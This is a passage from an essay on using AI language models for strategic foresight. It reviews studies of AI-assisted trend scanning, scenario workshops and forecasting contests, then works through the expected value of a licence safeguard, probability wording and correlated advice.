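But a false scenario can change a decision just as easily as a sound one. A town that set land aside for family aeroplanes after reading Ogburn's book in 1946 would have wasted the land. Webb also calls a scenario "a form of prediction", which suggests that someone should check it. Planners could check whether their decision turned out better than the one they would otherwise have made, but they rarely know how the other choice would have gone. They could more easily check whether the effects they prepared for happened more often than those they dismissed.

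### What foresight teams report

The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries for the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two thirds already used AI in their work. Of these users, 69 percent used it to find or group trends, 63 percent to develop scenarios and 60 percent to scan for emerging issues.

When users named the benefits, 39 percent mentioned saving time and only 7 percent mentioned better quality or scope. The most common worry, at 30 percent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. People who used AI only for basic research thought it sped up their work by about 10 to 15 percent.

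Among users, 43 percent called AI highly useful or essential, compared with 16 percent of non-users. People who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so this gap doesn't show that trying AI convinces people it is useful. The survey also dates from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

*Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight*, by René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt (Futures, July 2026), examines how a team at Siemens Professional Education, the company's training arm, spots trends and chooses new initiatives. People did all the work in 2023 and had help from generative AI in 2025.

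| Siemens Professional Education | 2023, people only | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to draft one trend profile | about 3.5 | about 1.25 |
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

Siemens's whole cycle took as long as before because the company ties it to its annual planning. Routine analysis took about half as much work, but spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately. Queensland University of Technology advertises much larger savings, promising cost cuts of 60 percent in the headline of *Outsmarting uncertainty*.

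More than five times as many reports yielded only 19 percent more trends, so most of the extra reading probably repeated or confirmed what the team would have found anyway. This repetition can still be useful, because a trend had to appear in two independent sources to make the list, and participants thought they were less likely to forget something important. But they found it harder to choose among so many trends. The number of priority initiatives doubled, which could mean that the team found more good ideas or that it became less selective.

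Staff chose all the sources before the AI read any of them, and 57 experts then challenged its early ideas for initiatives. AI had no role in choosing the exercise's topic. The researchers don't claim that AI caused all the differences, since two years had passed and the world had changed. They also didn't test whether the 87 trends from 2025 were a better guide to the future than the 73 from 2023, and it is too early to know.

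### Workshops with and without AI

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared scenario workshops at three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers at one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, while 22 managers at the other two used a tool built on Google's Gemini. On a five-point scale, the managers with AI rated their workshops 4.41 for efficient use of time, compared with 3.40 from the managers without it. They were also more satisfied with the quality of the insights (4.27 compared with 3.80).

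The managers may have rated the AI workshops higher for efficiency because they felt that they got more done, not because the workshops were shorter, since all were designed to last four hours. The two AI workshops produced an average of 25.5 outside forces and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 14 and 7 in the other workshop. All three ended with three scenarios.

Those counts compare one workshop with two, so they are weak evidence, and the difference may be due to the firms themselves. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 and 0.088, neither of which is statistically significant. Both are too low, since the test statistics in the same table imply about 0.15 and 0.20.

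In a randomised comparison using futures wheels, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*) had 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from outside Europe and the United States, think through the risks of AI companions. Five teams started from risks listed by AI practitioners, and the other six from the same number of risks written by language models.

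To get those risks, the researchers started with standard roles, such as developers, users and regulators. A model played each role and suggested other people with a stake in the chatbot, whom the researchers also simulated. The simulated people passed ideas to one another through a network. The tool favoured risks raised by those who linked otherwise separate groups, such as a parent who connected the home with the school. The simulated parent raised the risk that a child would rely on the chatbot so much that they would not learn to deal with other people.

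| Average number of risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from models' risks |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |

This is the most direct evidence that a model can help people think of downstream effects. The teams with practitioners' risks drew on average one second-order and one third-order effect for each first-order effect, so they seemed to follow a single chain of effects from each. The other teams branched more.

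However, only 11 teams took part, and a couple of talkative ones could account for much of the difference. No team started from a blank sheet or from an ordinary chatbot's list, so it isn't clear how much the simulated network contributed. The risks also weren't necessarily new, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier writers had described the parent's worry. No one checked which risks came true.

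How much AI helps people assess a technology's effects may depend on the subject. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 people. AI improved the assessments of a companion chatbot, but not those of a tool for allocating donated kidneys. Perhaps a model's general ideas are less useful on specialised topics, where the important effects depend on rules and habits that outsiders don't know.

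Models can also fill in the wheel by themselves. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 86 to 110 consequences for each of four uses of AI, and 290 experts evaluated the results. The paper's subtitle recommends using agents for breadth and experts for judgment. That division makes sense, but the experts' judgments are also forecasts and need checking.

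An early test shows that a scenario can be convincing without being informative. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, asked 42 experts to distinguish one-sentence scenarios written by those models from ones written by people. The experts judged the models' sentences to be human work more often than they did the sentences people had written. Yet the models' scenarios barely differed from one decade to the next. In GPT-4's scenarios, renewable hydrogen was a mainstream source of energy by 2030, a vital one by 2040 and an integral one by 2050. These models are long out of date, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

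### A contest to pick the winners

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, checked predictions against outcomes for 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Models and people read summaries of about 500 words, without the projects' names or the money raised so far, and predicted which projects would raise the most.

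Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the projects by number of wins. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects.

| | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 79% | 0.74 |
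| Best investor | 67% | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 56% | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | about 52% | 0.04 |

The paper's introduction puts the best human, an investor, at about 60 percent, but the detailed results give 67. Gemini's lead over this investor could be chance (p = 0.063), while its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't. Gemini was the best of about twenty models, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would win. In a second contest with 26 projects and no human participants, the models finished in a roughly similar order but did slightly worse.

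The managers did much better when judged by the money their choices raised. Their top five projects raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with only 50 percent for the best investor's top five. Totals ranged from $10 to about $482,000, so a few projects mattered far more than the rest, and the managers made most of their mistakes among the mediocre ones. Similarly, a planner who foresees that a technology will empty the city centre has done well, even if they misjudge ten minor effects.

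Fundraising is a narrow outcome. Backers decide within weeks whether they want a product, and the total raised doesn't show whether the product was delivered or changed anyone's habits. Predicting that total is closer to forecasting adoption than to forecasting downstream effects. Csaszar and colleagues point out that their test also leaves out the reactions of competitors and regulators, which make up many second-order effects.

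### When does a human opinion help?

When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's ranking, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini's ranking with another strong model's raised it from 0.74 to 0.77, though that gain could be chance.

Combining a model's estimates with a person's can be less accurate than using the model alone. Suppose the model is typically off by 10 points and the person by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two will typically be off by √(10² + 20²)/2, or about 11 points, which is slightly worse than the model alone. If the person is typically off by only 12 points, the average will be off by about 8, which is better than either. A second opinion therefore helps only if it makes different mistakes and is either nearly as accurate as the first or given much less weight.

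Those conditions sometimes hold. Bickley reports that, in the survey experiments described earlier, combining GPT-4's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The Kickstarter researchers also combined rankings only after everyone had finished, so they didn't test whether people and models do better when they work together.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports an experiment on people working with a model. According to Csaszar and colleagues' summary, using the model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

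### An unlikely effect and a cheap safeguard

A decision-maker doesn't always need an accurate forecast, because even an unlikely effect can justify a safeguard if the harm would be large and the safeguard is cheap.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A county is about to license grocery drones, and a model's output includes a warning that village shops may close as a result. Officials put the chance at 5 percent. If the shops closed, the county would have to spend £2 million on buses and mobile shops. The county could add a clause to the licence that lets it limit flights if the shops' takings fall sharply. The clause costs £20,000 in legal work and monitoring. If the shops are heading for closure, the clause saves an average of £1 million, after subtracting the cost of limiting flights.

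The clause could also cause harm if takings fell because of a recession. The county would then limit the flights needlessly, costing residents and firms £150,000. Suppose the chance of such a false alarm is 10 percent if the drones aren't a threat to the shops.

| What happens | Chance | Value of the clause | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones would have closed the shops | 5% | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
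| No threat, but a false alarm | 9.5% | −£150,000 | −£14,250 |
| No threat and no false alarm | 85.5% | £0 | £0 |
| Cost of adding the clause | 100% | −£20,000 | −£20,000 |
| Total | | | £15,750 |

The clause is worth adding, even though the shops will probably be fine without it. It breaks even when the probability of harm to the shops is about 3.4 percent. An official who ignored false alarms would put the break-even probability at 2 percent and adopt too many safeguards.

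The quality of the alarm matters as much as the forecast. If the chance of a false alarm were 30 percent instead of 10, the clause would lose £12,750 on average.

Estimating the probability of each effect still matters when a model lists many possible effects. Suppose it lists 20 effects like this one, each with a similar safeguard and a true chance of 1 percent. Each safeguard would then lose the county about £25,000 on average, and adopting all 20 would lose about half a million pounds. The county needs to know which effects have a 5 percent chance and which have a 1 percent chance, but there is no good evidence that models or people can tell those apart for slow social effects.

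Officials don't need an exact figure. If they think 1 percent and 15 percent are equally credible, they can use the average of 8 percent, which is well above the break-even point. A clause like this also eases the Collingridge dilemma by keeping the technology easier to change later.

### What does "possible" mean?

An accurate forecast can mislead a reader if the model states the probability in words instead of numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. Both groups ranked the expressions in the same order, but the models put "possible" at about 51 percent, while people put it at 37 percent.

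The models also gave higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". People's averages for the two words added up to 85, and the models' to about 96. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's report may therefore assume a lower risk than the number the model assigns to the word. Some of the difference could come from changes in how people use these words, since the human studies are decades old.

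The clause makes sense for the county whether "possible" means 37 or 51 percent, since both are far above the 3.4 percent threshold. The difference would matter for an expensive measure that pays off only above 45 percent. "Very unlikely" could mean either 1 or 5 percent, and the clause makes sense only at 5 percent.

The simple remedy is to ask the model for a number instead of a word. Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, had them turn it into a word, and later asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

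### When everyone gets the same advice

Advisers who use the same model may all overlook the same effect. Suppose ten counties each hire an adviser who has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the threat to shops. If the advisers work independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one model that behaves the same way each time, the chance is 30 percent.

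Models' answers to open questions vary less than people's, although human advisers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same newspapers and go to the same conferences. Judgments in the Kickstarter contest showed a similar pattern. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects almost alike, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, while the three investors agreed with one another only modestly. Consulting five versions of the same model may therefore add little to consulting one.

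Shared advice is especially risky when a forecast can change what happens. Merton described warnings that prevent what they predict, but a forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If a bank reads that village shops are likely to close, it may stop lending to them.

Suppose a shop has a 20 percent chance of closing if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast scare off enough lenders to add 5 points to that risk. Publishing a forecast of 20 percent raises the risk to 30 percent, and publishing 30 raises it to 35. The only accurate forecast is 40 percent. A forecaster who published it for shops like this in many villages would be perfectly calibrated, but about twice as many shops would close as if there had been no forecast.

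A useful warning can score badly. If a forecaster puts a risk at 60 percent and a county responds well enough to cut it to 10 percent, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent.

If banks all consult the same model, they may all stop lending to the shops at once, whereas if only one bank consults it, the others may still lend. To reduce this problem, a planner can ask for a separate forecast for each action the county could take, such as doing nothing or supporting the shops, and later score only the forecast for the action it took.

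### Getting more from a model's advice

People should write their own list of effects before they see the model's. Cristofaro et al. (2026) report that people who use generative AI often engage less with a problem than people who use search engines. Govers advises that early in a brainstorming session, AI should offer only hints, and only when the group gets stuck or keeps returning to the same ideas. A model can still add a lot later, as BLIP did for computer scientists who had already gone through their own ideas.

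It makes sense to get a second opinion from another developer's model and from people who know the place or trade. One of the scenarios should be that little changes, since planners can easily forget that possibility when they have 100 vivid effects in front of them. If the model summarises reports, each claim should link to its source passage. The Siemens team had no systematic record of sources, so a reviewer could accept a statement about a trend without knowing where it came from.

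The planners can then choose the few chains that would change a decision and ask for a probability for each link, given that the previous one has happened. Each link also needs an indicator. For the drones, these might be:

| Link | Indicator | What the county does |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers order groceries by drone | Drones' share of grocery orders | Below 2% after two years: stop tracking the later links |
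| They buy less at the village shop | Shop takings, compared with villages that have no drones | Fall at least 15% further than elsewhere: limit flights |
| Shops close | Owners who apply to turn a shop into a house | Twice the usual number: offer temporary support |

The comparison with other villages is meant to prevent false alarms. A recession would lower takings everywhere, so the county wouldn't blame the drones for the drop.

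The county should also save and date both lists, the probabilities, and the effects it decided to ignore. In five years, someone who doesn't know which items came from the model could check what happened. Siemens could do the same with its 73 trends from 2023 and 87 from 2025 to see whether the longer list was better.
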